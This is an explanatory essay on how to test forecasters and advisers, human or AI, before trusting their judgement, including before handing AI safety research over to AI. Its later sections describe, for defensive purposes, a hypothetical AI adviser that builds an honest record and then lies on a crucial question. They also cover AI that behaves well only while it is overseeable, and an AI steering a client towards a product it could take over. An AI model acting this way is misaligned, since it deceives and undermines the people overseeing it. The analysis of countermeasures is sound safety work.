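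The other study tried the method on questions without answers. In August 2020, two teams of proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change the number of American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They estimated that the most effective option, a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, would save over 40,000 lives that year. Later research supported their view that banning large gatherings would do little, but often found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they had ranked as the best single policy. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs.

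The forecasters also estimated total deaths, which anyone could check later. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams had read the same epidemiological models and news, so their agreement did not protect them from shared errors.

The answer can also depend on the choice of panel. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, while the median expert put it at 6%. A newcomer rewarded for matching one of those medians should give that number, whatever they believe.

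A simpler version scores a forecaster against the crowd's current forecast. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* suggests this as a way to find talented forecasters without waiting for questions to resolve. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* estimates that a bot that matched the crowd perfectly would rank in the top 5% of individuals. But the bot could do this by copying the crowd. An adviser who knows something the crowd doesn't would also lose points for using that knowledge. Karger and colleagues address the second problem with large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that people can look up, but not with an unpopular insight.

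### Asking a better judge later

Matching a panel is harder to justify for conceptual advice, where the panel may be as confused as the adviser. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) nevertheless proposes similar methods for judging how insightful an explanation is. Another option is an AI judge. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trains a forecasting agent by having a second model grade each stretch of the agent's work against a rubric. The judge is given only that stretch and the agent's summary of its beliefs at the start of it. The reward is immediate, but the judge isn't given the outcome, so the agent could learn the polished style that Arun warns about.

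A later judge would have more evidence and might reason better than anyone does today. Suppose an adviser recommends a research agenda in 2026, and the client announces that the most trusted AI evaluator available in 2036 will grade the recommendation from 0 to 100. Forecasters predict the grade in 2026, the client acts on their prediction, and the forecasters will be scored on it in 2036. The evaluator doesn't have to grade every recommendation. If the client has a thousand and will send a random 50 to the evaluator, the forecasters have to take all thousand seriously because any of them could be graded.

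The forecasters would still wait ten years for their scores, but the client could add a recursive chain, in which the forecasters predict next year's prediction of the grade. The weaknesses of the chain would then apply too.

The judge will have access to the agenda's outcome, and Fischhoff's students show how hard it is to ignore a known outcome, so a sound recommendation that failed through bad luck may get a low grade. The judge also can't observe what the rejected agendas would have produced. If its developers trained it on the same literature that misled the adviser, it may repeat the adviser's mistake, and forecasters who know this will predict a high grade. Nobody seems to have tested how accurate such grades would be.

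### An error that passes every test

All of these methods are more useful for ruling out bad advisers than for identifying good ones. An adviser who gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning has made a mistake whoever wins, and one whose forecast swings between 20% and 80% every week is probably overreacting to the news. But an adviser can avoid both faults and still be badly wrong, and the methods are least useful when most other people share the adviser's error.

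In 2022, for example, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Suppose one of them had also given a 97.7% chance that it wouldn't, and had kept both figures for the next two years. Her forecasts would have been consistent, each would have predicted the next perfectly, and they would have shown no excess movement. A panel of other superforecasters would have agreed with her, and a judge in early 2024 might well have agreed too. There might not have been any clear evidence against her until AI won the gold medal.

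## Handing AI safety strategy and conceptual research to AI

A shared error matters most in a field where clear evidence may arrive too late, and AI safety could be such a field. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt imagines a company that will soon have AI too capable for people to supervise. The company hands this AI nearly all the work of making the next systems safe, including research on questions nobody knows how to settle and decisions about when to build more capable AI. Greenblatt thinks a rushed handover would be hugely risky, but that a company with very little time might have no better option.

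He mostly sets aside the possibility that the AI is deliberately deceiving its testers. Even an honest AI could give bad strategic advice, and the company would need some way to find out.

### Why human review falls short

One problem is that AIs could produce more work than people can check. Greenblatt imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI working at perhaps 50 times human speed for months. In three months, each copy would do the equivalent of 12.5 years of work. Greenblatt thinks that conceptual research, unlike work in some fields, isn't much easier to check than to produce, because a reviewer needs so much of the same context. People might need years, or at least many months, to check a project that would have taken them several years to do.

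Extra time may not help either. In philosophy, for example, people can't get a highly accurate answer just by working on a question for longer. An AI trained on reviewers' verdicts may learn to imitate the reviewers, working faster but repeating their mistakes.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, describes a similar problem for anyone who delegates a hard question to an expert. When results are years away, the client has to judge the expert's reasoning, which relies on knowledge the client lacks. Stuhlmüller proposes breaking the question into parts the client can judge.

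Ought tested this with a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. Two experts read the article and answered questions from a judge who hadn't. One expert was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge, who asked narrower and narrower questions until the dispute depended on a quotation. (The makers of a television programme had built a small boat from the material but doubted that a ship would work.) This method suits questions that a text can answer, but there may be no text that shows whether a research agenda rests on a sound idea. Greenblatt also doubts that better review methods will speed people up enough in every important field.

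### Greenblatt's proposed tests

Since people can't check all of the real work, Greenblatt wants to test the AI on similar work. One option is to use a field that people understand better, such as string theory. Developers could remove recent results from the training data and see whether the AI makes the same progress physicists made. He expects this to be the most thorough test of research ability, though difficult to set up. It would be less useful for testing strategic decisions, where historical examples are harder to use.

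Another option is a trial project in AI safety itself. If the AI will later work unsupervised for five months, the company could first give it a one-month project. At 50 times human speed, that is more than four years of human work, and the real job would be only five times longer. But someone would still have to judge the result. Employers also know fairly well how human recruits differ from one another, but have much less experience with how AI systems differ.

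Greenblatt also suggests asking the AI to reproduce or improve on unpublished research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which both study risks from advanced AI, have unreleased conceptual work. An AI is unlikely to have seen this work in training, so the test avoids most leakage. However, the work may be wrong, and an AI that correctly rejected it might appear to fail.

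His fourth test uses forecasting, but only if developers have kept it out of the AI's training. They would give the AI a huge amount of computing power, ask for the most accurate forecasts it can make, and later compare those forecasts with what happened. A capable AI that was really trying might train a copy of itself on old questions, notice how the new questions differ, and decide how much to trust each method. If developers had already trained it on thousands of forecasting questions, a good score might reflect only a practised routine.

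Forecasting is easy to score, which also makes it one of the best ways to train judgement, and Greenblatt recommends it for that purpose too. But training on forecasts makes them less useful as an independent test. Developers could train on some kinds of task and test on others, then swap them. They would still need evidence that good forecasters make good strategists, and the 2022 tournament found no clear link between short-run accuracy and views about the long run.

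### Simulating past predictions

A way of reasoning can have a track record too, but the people who use it have rarely made enough predictions to score. Greenblatt suggests AI could simulate the predictions they would have made.

For example, researchers could ask a model trained only on text from before 2016 to predict the next ten years of AI, once by extending trend lines and once by arguing from theories about how intelligent agents behave. They could score both sets of predictions the same day.

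Apart from leakage, the main danger is that the researchers know what happened and might unintentionally write better instructions for the method they know should win. Those ten years also favour any method that always expects rapid progress, so the researchers should repeat the test on other technologies, including some that stalled.

### Greenblatt's doubts

Greenblatt expects these tests to provide a decent amount of evidence but not high assurance. If the company has only a few months, he thinks the testing will probably be "a huge mess". He is also very uncertain how anyone would turn the results into a probability that the handover will go well.

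Nobody knows how good the AI's judgement has to be, either. Greenblatt names four people in AI safety who disagree a great deal, including Rohin Shah and Nate Soares. He guesses that an AI that reasoned as well as any of them would be good enough, though poor choices might make its work about five times slower. This may be too optimistic. Some experts think their opponents' research won't work on the most capable systems. If they are right, an AI that shared the opponents' views could produce research that fails on those systems, rather than just taking longer.

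### Can AI predict the results of research?

Part of research judgement is knowing which ideas will work, and experiments can test that quickly. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and had language models predict which idea had done better on at least three benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search for papers published before June 2024. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with about 52% before the extra training.

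They also asked 25 researchers to judge 45 of the pairs, with five researchers on each topic. The majority view of the five was right on 48.9% of the pairs and the AI system on 64.4%, a difference of only seven pairs. On a simple test that treats their answers as separate samples, a gap at least this large would arise about 14% of the time if the two were equally good. The researchers also spent only nine minutes on each pair, but the marking was harsher for the AI, which had to give the same answer when the two ideas appeared in the opposite order.

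The cleanest test used unpublished ideas. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. The AI system was right on 21 of 33 comparisons (63.6%), but coin flips would do at least that well 8% of the time.

A much smaller model can learn a similar skill. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained one on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. A version that explained its choices was right 71.35% of the time, so a client who wanted reasons would have to accept less accuracy. The main test used ideas from the same years as the training data, so it is a weaker test of forecasting than the one Wen and colleagues ran.

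*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called BrainBench. Each question shows two versions of a published abstract, one with altered results, and the task is to pick the original. Each model's answer was the version it scored as more predictable text. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% correct, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Among the fifth of human answers with the highest self-rated expertise, 66.2% were correct.

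Wen and colleagues consider this task easy, because even a small model can score above 80% after training. The model is also shown the real result, so it only has to recognise it. The models did much worse when they were given only the altered sentences, which suggests that they relied on the description of the methods and not just on odd wording.

The difficulty of questions for people and for models was also only weakly correlated (0.15), which suggests that combining their answers could help. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* explores this idea with 100 BrainBench questions on which the models' lead was smaller.

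The task can be much harder when the answer isn't in the text provided. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, some of which ask for a number or an explanation. Models from 2025 and earlier were right 14 to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which outcomes they were likely to predict correctly. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they thought least predictable to about 80% on those they thought most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed at about 20% however predictable they thought the outcome was. A laboratory could therefore have used the experts' judgments of predictability to decide which of their predictions to trust, but the models' judgments would not have helped it do the same.

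Newer models predict experimental results better when they can read about earlier experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much various changes would improve an AI system. They had 2,653 experimental records from nine research settings. Across five settings, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.51 without past records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. In a separate test, records from other settings raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73.

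This is encouraging for Greenblatt's plan, which depends on AI applying what it learns on easy-to-check work to harder work. But the transfer was between similar projects, all of which involved training small language models. The study also had no human baseline.

All of these tests rely on results that somebody has already measured. Mule and colleagues point out that a novel and well-argued idea can still fail in practice. An idea can also score best on every benchmark but still rest on a mistaken concept, if the benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Conceptual advice often has to address that possibility.

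### What would a sound agenda predict?

One can draw predictions from a conceptual claim by asking its supporter what they expect to see if it is true but not if it is false. Greenblatt's list of research ideas includes training an AI to observe its own internal states accurately, then asking it what has gone wrong in its training. An adviser might say that this agenda is sound, meaning that the method would reveal a harmful goal in the first AI systems to outperform human experts.

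Nobody can safely test that claim directly, but researchers could try the method on weaker models. They could give each of 50 models a different hidden preference, such as favouring a particular airline, and ask the models what they prefer. The adviser and a critic would agree beforehand on how likely each result is if the agenda is sound and if it isn't. Each prediction resolves by the end of 2027. The numbers are illustrative.

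| Prediction | Chance if sound | Chance if unsound | Yes multiplies the odds by | No multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 of the 50 models name their hidden preference | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| At least 20 still do so after further training that rewards pleasing answers | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| When models fail, most say they don't know instead of naming a wrong preference | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.57 |
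| A year after the agenda begins, at least three of five named critics say the results made them more confident in it | 50% | 25% | 2 | 0.67 |

The third prediction is about how the method fails. If the models usually answer "I don't know", researchers will know when to use another method, but confident wrong answers would be much more dangerous.

Suppose a funder starts with a 20% chance that the agenda is sound, or odds of 1 to 4. If the first three predictions come true, and the results are independent, the odds rise ninefold and the chance rises to 69%. If all three fail, the chance falls to about 3%. Including the critics' approval would raise the chance from 69% to 82%, but the critics will have read the same experiments. If their opinions depend only on those results, the funder should leave the last row out of the calculation.

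The adviser should also predict the critics' main objection, which might be that the models had learned to spot signs of a planted preference and weren't observing themselves. An adviser who predicts this objection understands the dispute but may still be wrong about which side is right.

Even if all four predictions come true, the funder won't know whether the method works on a far more capable AI whose goals nobody planted. Such a system might not have anything that fits the word "goal". The experiments also don't compare the agenda with other uses of the same researchers' time. The funder will still have to use judgement on these parts of the original claim.

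### Questions that miss the concept

Sempere argues that this problem is common in forecasting about AI. His colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". Organisers can choose one and make it precise, but it may then no longer capture what people wanted to know. For example, naming an airline is precise but isn't the same as self-knowledge.

One partial remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers. Researchers could also test whether a model can predict its own behaviour in unfamiliar situations, or detect when someone has altered its internal activity. An agenda that succeeded on all of these tests would be harder to dismiss as a trick. But someone has to decide which tests to include and how to weight them, and forecasting many very similar questions can be dull.

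Sempere would like more forecasting questions tied to decisions, such as whether particular safety agendas will succeed, but admits that these may be worse questions to forecast. Some views also imply few short-term predictions that their supporters would bet on. He thinks a series of public conversations in 2021 showed this to be true of the views at MIRI, whose researchers are very worried about AI. If someone believes that AI will appear safe until it suddenly becomes catastrophic, years of good behaviour wouldn't count against that belief.

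Even so, incomplete tests can remove bad advisers, as consistency checks do. Suppose a company has 100 candidate AI advisers, of which 20 have good judgement. A test passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. It rejects 56 bad advisers and two good ones, so the share of good advisers among those left rises from 20% to 43%. A second, independent test with the same pass rates would raise the share to 69%.

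If the bad advisers passed the first test because they share a mistake with the people who wrote it, a second test by the same people may remove hardly any of them. The company should therefore choose tests that are likely to go wrong for different reasons, such as an experiment and a panel of critics rather than two panels from the same field.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Some conceptual questions have no experiments to draw on. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) define a conceptual question roughly as one where arguments can make progress even though nobody can realistically look up the answer and there is no accepted method for finding it. They think people can judge an argument more reliably than a conclusion, especially if they see what the argument is replying to. For example, two philosophers may disagree about whether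 utilitarianism is true but agree that an objection to it is serious.

Their dataset has 951 critiques of short texts on subjects including AI safety, ethics and decision theory. Human raters scored each critique on several questions, such as whether it addresses a central point and how successfully it attacks that point. In one example, a text claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

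1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. Therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection because the premise only describes what somebody believes. Three human raters gave the objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The human raters gave top or near-top marks to a different critique, that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise.

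Cooper and colleagues compared how models ranked critiques of the same text with how the study's main rater ranked them. GPT-5 had the lowest error, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random scores. More capable models generally did better, but letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. The researchers suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current ones may do better.

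A good score could also overstate how well a model judges critiques. Critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, and long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising the style. Emery Cooper provided 946 of the 1,458 ratings, and her ratings were the standard for the ranking, so a model that matched them perfectly would have shown only that it can predict her opinions.

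Predicting experts' opinions is different from being right. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, individual researchers agreed with the majority view on their pair of ideas 75% of the time, but the majority was right only 48.9% of the time. An AI that always predicted the majority view would have seemed to understand the field very well, but would have picked the better idea only about half the time.

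Such a gap can last for decades. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. One of their objections was that he had no plausible force to move them. This was a good argument against his theory as it then stood, and a panel in 1930 could fairly have rated it highly. But training an AI to predict the panel's conclusion would have taught it that continents don't move, and surveying critics a year later would not have corrected the error.

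### Improving the reasoning first

Greenblatt wants developers to improve AI's conceptual reasoning before they hand safety work over to it, without making it more capable in general. A company could then hand over to a weaker system, which would be easier to oversee and less likely to be deceptive. He thinks companies won't do enough of this for commercial reasons alone, because customers mostly reward work they can check quickly. His suggestions include training on forecasting, on games that require decisions under heavy uncertainty, and on large amounts of human feedback. Cooper and colleagues made their dataset with a similar aim. But better strategic reasoning could also make an AI better at deceiving people.

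Developers would have to check that the training improved the AI's reasoning and didn't just make it agree with its teachers. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses 747 of the rated critiques to compare models before and after another kind of training, but the comparison measures only how closely the models agree with the human rater.

Greenblatt suggests a more revealing experiment, which is to train an AI with weak supervision and then test it with better supervision. The argument dataset would allow a small version. When its raters disagreed strongly, they discussed the critique and sometimes revised their scores, but the researchers kept the originals. Someone could train a model only on the original scores and see whether its scores for unseen critiques are closer to the raters' original or revised ones. If they were closer to the revised scores, the model would have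 learned something better than the raters' first impressions. The experiment could not reveal mistakes the raters still shared after discussion.

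## Forecasters who pass the test without deserving trust

Most of the tests so far are designed to catch honest mistakes, but some advisers only want to look trustworthy. Such an adviser can build a well-calibrated record without knowing anything about the subject. If they do know it well, they can answer honestly for years, then mislead the client when they have the most to gain.

### Calibration without knowledge

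Suppose a forecaster states the chance of rain every morning and learns by evening whether it rained. She knows nothing about weather, and an adversary who controls it wants to ruin her calibration. If she follows a fixed rule that the adversary has worked out, he can do so by making it rain whenever she says less than 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 percentage points.

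In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can become well calibrated even when an adversary chooses the weather, if she chooses her forecasts partly at random. The adversary may know her method and all her past forecasts, but he has to choose each day's weather before he sees that day's random draw. Given enough days, her calibration error will almost certainly fall below any level she likes, whatever weather he chooses.

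A simple method shows how this is possible. The forecaster uses only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each of these values, she compares the number of rainy days with the number her forecasts implied. Here are two neighbouring values from her record:

| Forecast | Days used | Rainy days implied | Actual rainy days | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 11 | +3 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 8 | −2 |

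Today she says 40% with probability 0.4 and 50% with probability 0.6. Rain would add to the surplus at 40% but reduce the shortfall at 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. She chose these probabilities so that the effects balance. The sum of her squared errors is now 3² + 2² = 13, and on average it will increase to about 13.5 whether the day is wet or dry, so the adversary has almost no control over it. As the days pass, her errors become small relative to the number of forecasts, down to a limit set by the 10-point steps. She can lower that limit by using finer steps.

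She can always find a suitable pair, because it can't rain less often than a 0% forecast implies or more often than a 100% forecast implies. If one of the values has no error, she uses that one. Otherwise, a surplus of rain must turn into a shortfall somewhere between 0% and 100%.

The proof in *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) is more general and treats forecasting as a game. If the adversary had to announce first how likely he was to choose each possible sequence of weather, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day, state it, and be well calibrated. The minimax theorem, a result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, implies that the order of announcement doesn't matter if both players can randomise. The forecaster must therefore have a randomised strategy that works even when the adversary announces nothing.

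The method is also fairly quick. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) report in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the error beyond a small fixed tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts. Making a hundred times as many forecasts therefore cuts this excess error to a tenth.

### What a calibrated record is worth

An adviser who always states the base rate is also calibrated without being able to tell one case from another, but he has to know the base rate, and the randomising forecaster doesn't. The table shows three forecasters in a place where dry and wet days alternate. The first two rows come from Foster and Hart (2023) and the last from Foster and Vohra's survey.

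| Forecasts for dry and wet days | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0% and 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A client who looked only at calibration would rank the third forecaster last, although her forecasts are far more useful than the first forecaster's.

The client could also require calibration on odd and even days separately, but this would still miss simple patterns. If two wet days always alternate with two dry ones, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated on both odd and even days, yet anyone who looked at the previous two days could predict the weather perfectly. The client could add a check for days that follow two dry ones, and others like it. But Foster and Vohra describe a later theorem showing that a forecaster can eventually pass every such check that a computer program could carry out, again without knowing anything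 about the weather.

The randomising forecaster also has to do clearly better than the base-rate benchmark to show that she knows something. That benchmark is the score for always stating the true base rate, which nobody knew beforehand. The formula that splits the Brier score into parts implies that once her calibration error is close to zero, her score can't be much worse than the benchmark, even if she knows nothing.

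Calibration still has some value to a client, because calibrated forecasts are safe to take at face value, even if they contain very little information. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that a calibrated forecaster is calibrated under every bounded proper score, a class that excludes the logarithmic score. They also show that someone who acts on the forecasts could not have done noticeably better by treating every "70%" as some other number.

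The trick also requires regular feedback. The nuclear specialists of 1997 couldn't have used it, because they answered all their 25-year questions at once, but an AI system that answers hundreds of short-term questions a week could.

### Which other tests can an ignorant forecaster pass?

Calibration might just be a badly chosen test. But Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that meets these conditions:

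1. The test reaches a verdict after a finite number of forecasts.
2. Whatever process produces the events, a forecaster who states its true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. The forecaster knows the test and may randomise.

She can then pass with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of events, where the probability comes only from her own random choices.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, studied tests with no deadline, which can collect data forever and reject a forecaster at any point. Such a test must still pass a true expert with probability 1 − ε. It must also be "future-independent", meaning that if it rejects one forecaster on some date, it would also reject anyone else who had made the same forecasts up to then. An ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it with probability 1 − ε − δ, for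 any δ above zero, however long the record. For example, if a true expert passes with probability 95%, the ignorant forecaster can pass with probability 94.9%.

The proof uses the same kind of game as before. For any probabilities that nature might use, a forecaster who announces exactly those would pass. The minimax theorem then implies that there is a random strategy that works whichever probabilities nature uses.

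Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, gives a simple example of such a strategy. A client asks ten yes-or-no questions, which have 1,024 possible sets of answers. The forecaster passes if she gives the correct set a higher probability than a benchmark does. She starts with the benchmark's probabilities, picks one set at random, and moves all of its probability to the others. She fails only if the set she picked turns out to be correct, so she passes with a probability of 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%.

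The client could require her to give the right set at least ten times the benchmark's probability. If the benchmark is correct, nobody then has more than a 10% chance of passing, not even an expert who knows that it is correct and says so. This stricter test breaks Sandroni's second condition. Any test that escapes the theorem has to break at least one of his conditions or change the set-up in some other way.

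### Comparing forecasters with each other

The most useful change is to test several forecasters together. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) considers all the periods in which one forecaster gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise and another gives 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so if they keep disagreeing this way, at least one of them will fail. A true expert will certainly pass this "cross-calibration" test in the long run. A false expert tested alongside her will fail it, except under a set of possible processes that is small in a technical sense.

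In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) use a simpler test, which compares two forecasters. They multiply together the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened and favour the one with the higher product. This is equivalent to comparing total logarithmic scores on shared questions. If the true chance is always 40%, the product for a forecaster who says 40% will typically be about 90 times that of one who says 30% after 200 questions. They prove that if one of the two knows the true probabilities, the test can identify that person within a fixed time, unless the other's forecasts are nearly the same.

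Their guarantee depends on at least one of the two forecasters being informed. If neither is, the test still picks a winner. The forecasters also need to answer without seeing each other's forecasts. Foster and Hart describe how someone could copy an expert by noting how often events have happened when the expert said 70%, then stating that frequency the next time the expert says 70%. In the long run, the copier's Brier score will be at least as good as the expert's.

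### Other ways to rule out ignorant forecasters

A client can also restrict which theories a forecaster may offer. Suppose everyone agrees that a machine produces a "yes" with the same chance every time, and that this chance is a whole percentage from 1% to 99%. An expert who knows the machine can name the right percentage. An ignorant forecaster must guess, and a long run of results will show that she is wrong unless she gets the 1-in-99 guess right.

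Pomatto worked out when this approach succeeds. An outsider who doesn't know which permitted theory is true can average their predictions. The test can work only if some such average is far enough from every permitted theory. The forecaster then has to predict better than the outsider. In the machine example, an outsider who gives all 99 figures equal weight starts at 50% and changes his forecast as results arrive, which no permitted theory does.

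Olszewski and Sandroni reasonably object to restrictions this tight, because a client who knows that the machine's chance never changes can count the results and soon won't need an expert. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, found a similar pattern when the client starts with her own beliefs. Her test usually separates informed experts from ignorant ones, and the experts it wrongly rejects are those who tell her what she would soon have learned anyway. Looser restrictions may not help. For example, requiring every forecast to lie between 20% and 80% leaves the test as easy to cheat as before.

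Alternatively, the client can ask for a complete theory at the start, including what the forecaster would predict after every possible course of events. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test of this kind that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass. But few advisers on politics or business could supply such a theory, and Foster and Vohra warn that such a test can take an extremely long time to expose a fraud.

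Limits on computing power can help too, because the general theorems prove that a cheating strategy exists without showing that anyone could carry it out. With only 11 permitted forecasts and ten days of weather, the game in the proof has about 10¹⁰⁶⁵ strategies. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) presents a test in which the sequence of events can encode a large number followed by its prime factors. Forecasters fail if they gave the correct factors too low a probability. To be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster would have to factor large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer.

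That doesn't make calibration a reliable test, since the method in the rain example takes almost no computing. *Expressible inspections* (2013) notes that researchers have found an efficient cheating method for each calibration test. *Can theories be tested?*, by Chung, Lui and Pass, also proves an impossibility result for efficient tests when nature runs on an efficient algorithm.

A record that reports only calibration is therefore very weak evidence of knowledge. The client should ask for a Brier or logarithmic score on questions that rivals also answered. The tournaments and live contests already score forecasters this way, so the theorems don't undermine their results. The theorems matter more for a lone adviser or an AI company that advertises how often its 80% forecasts come true.

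### An adviser who misleads only when it pays

None of these comparisons can identify an adviser who is the best forecaster but plans to exploit the trust this earns. Suppose an AI system has answered 300 scored questions honestly. A government then asks it about the risk of a disaster. The system puts the risk at 60%, but it wants the government to do nothing, so it says 5%. The lie doesn't affect the system's record unless someone later scores the answer, and even then it worsens the expected Brier score by 0.30 on that question and by only 0.001 on average over all 301.

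A proper scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy for someone who cares only about the score. But an adviser may care more about what the client does, and a good record makes the client more likely to follow their advice even when it is bad.

Fund managers face a similar temptation. Foster and Vohra describe how managers can use derivatives to produce steady returns while hiding a risk of very large losses. A fund with a 1% chance of collapse each month has a 55% chance of surviving five years with a flawless record. Such a fund collapses at a random time, but a strategic adviser can choose to fail when it would do the most harm.

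A test of an AI system's knowledge can't stand in for a test of its honesty, because greater ability doesn't make a system more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked AI models neutral questions to find out what they believed, then put them under pressure to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest about them. The experiment measured lies that the researchers had encouraged, so it doesn't show how often a model would deceive people for purposes of its own.

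### What 300 clean answers can show

Suppose the client checks 300 answers and finds no serious failure. If the adviser failed at random on a share p of questions, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The client can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after n clean answers is roughly 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that an adviser fails less than once in a million questions would take about three million clean answers.

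Even a 1% limit on the rate of serious failures isn't very reassuring if the adviser will answer many important questions. At that rate, a thousand questions would produce about ten serious failures.

The rule also assumes that the adviser is no more likely to fail on the crucial question than on any of the 300. A strategic adviser deliberately breaks this assumption. The table shows how a client should update after 300 answers without a failure, using illustrative starting beliefs.

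| Type of adviser | Belief before | Chance of a clean record | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fails | 50% | 100% | 83% |
| Fails at random on 2% of questions | 40% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Misleads only on the crucial question | 10% | 100% | 17% |

The client has good reason to trust this adviser more than before, because the adviser is almost certainly not careless. But the chance that the adviser is strategic has gone up, and another 3,000 clean answers would leave it at 17%.

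Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares testing an AI system to *King Lear*. Two of Lear's daughters flatter him while he is deciding how to divide his kingdom, then show their contempt once they have it. Developers test an AI system while they can still modify it or shut it down, so a system with hidden aims would have reason to behave well until developers lost that control. Training against deception can also backfire. If developers punish every lie they catch, the system may learn to be honest or to lie only when nobody will notice, and test results would improve equally in either case.

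Greenblatt's tests for handing safety work to AI don't address this problem, because in his plan for Redwood Research he mostly assumes that developers have ruled out deliberate deception by other means. He also assumes that they have dealt with other causes of misleading tests, such as sabotaged training data or an AI that acts differently when it recognises a test. To justify these assumptions, developers would need a different kind of evidence, perhaps from research on what happens inside a model rather than on what it says.

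### Making deception harder

One precaution is to hide which answers the client will check. *The Alternative Factors Leading to Replication Crisis* illustrates this with experts who claim they can colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. They won't reveal the colouring, but they put each country's colour in a sealed envelope, and an observer opens the envelopes for two neighbours chosen at random. The experts then shuffle the colours and repeat the test.

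If the map has 100 borders and the claim is false, at least one border is wrong every time, so each check has at least a 1% chance of finding it. After 300 checks, the observer has a 95% chance of having caught the experts. The numbers are the same as in the rule of three, but this result is much stronger because the experts had to fill every envelope before they knew which ones the observer would open, so they could not safely cheat on any border.

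A client can copy this by collecting all the answers first and then choosing some at random for an expensive investigation. If the client checks 5% of them, the penalty for a lie has to be more than 19 times what the adviser would gain by getting away with it. No penalty is large enough if a successful lie would leave the client unable to punish anyone. Random checks also don't help with questions that no investigation can answer.

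Clients can also require predictions that follow from the advice. Suppose an AI recommends one of two software suppliers for a power grid because that supplier's product would be easier for the AI to take over. The client asks it to predict how many security flaws an outside team will find in each product over the next three months. An honest answer may contradict its recommendation, and a dishonest one will hurt its score within months. The client should choose the questions, because the adviser could avoid awkward ones. However, an AI that knows of a flaw the team will miss could still predict the results accurately and recommend the dangerous product.

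The client can also ask several advisers the crucial question. If each of three advisers independently has a 10% chance of misleading the client, all three will do so only 0.1% of the time. If the advisers disagree, the client has reason to investigate before acting, even without knowing who is lying.

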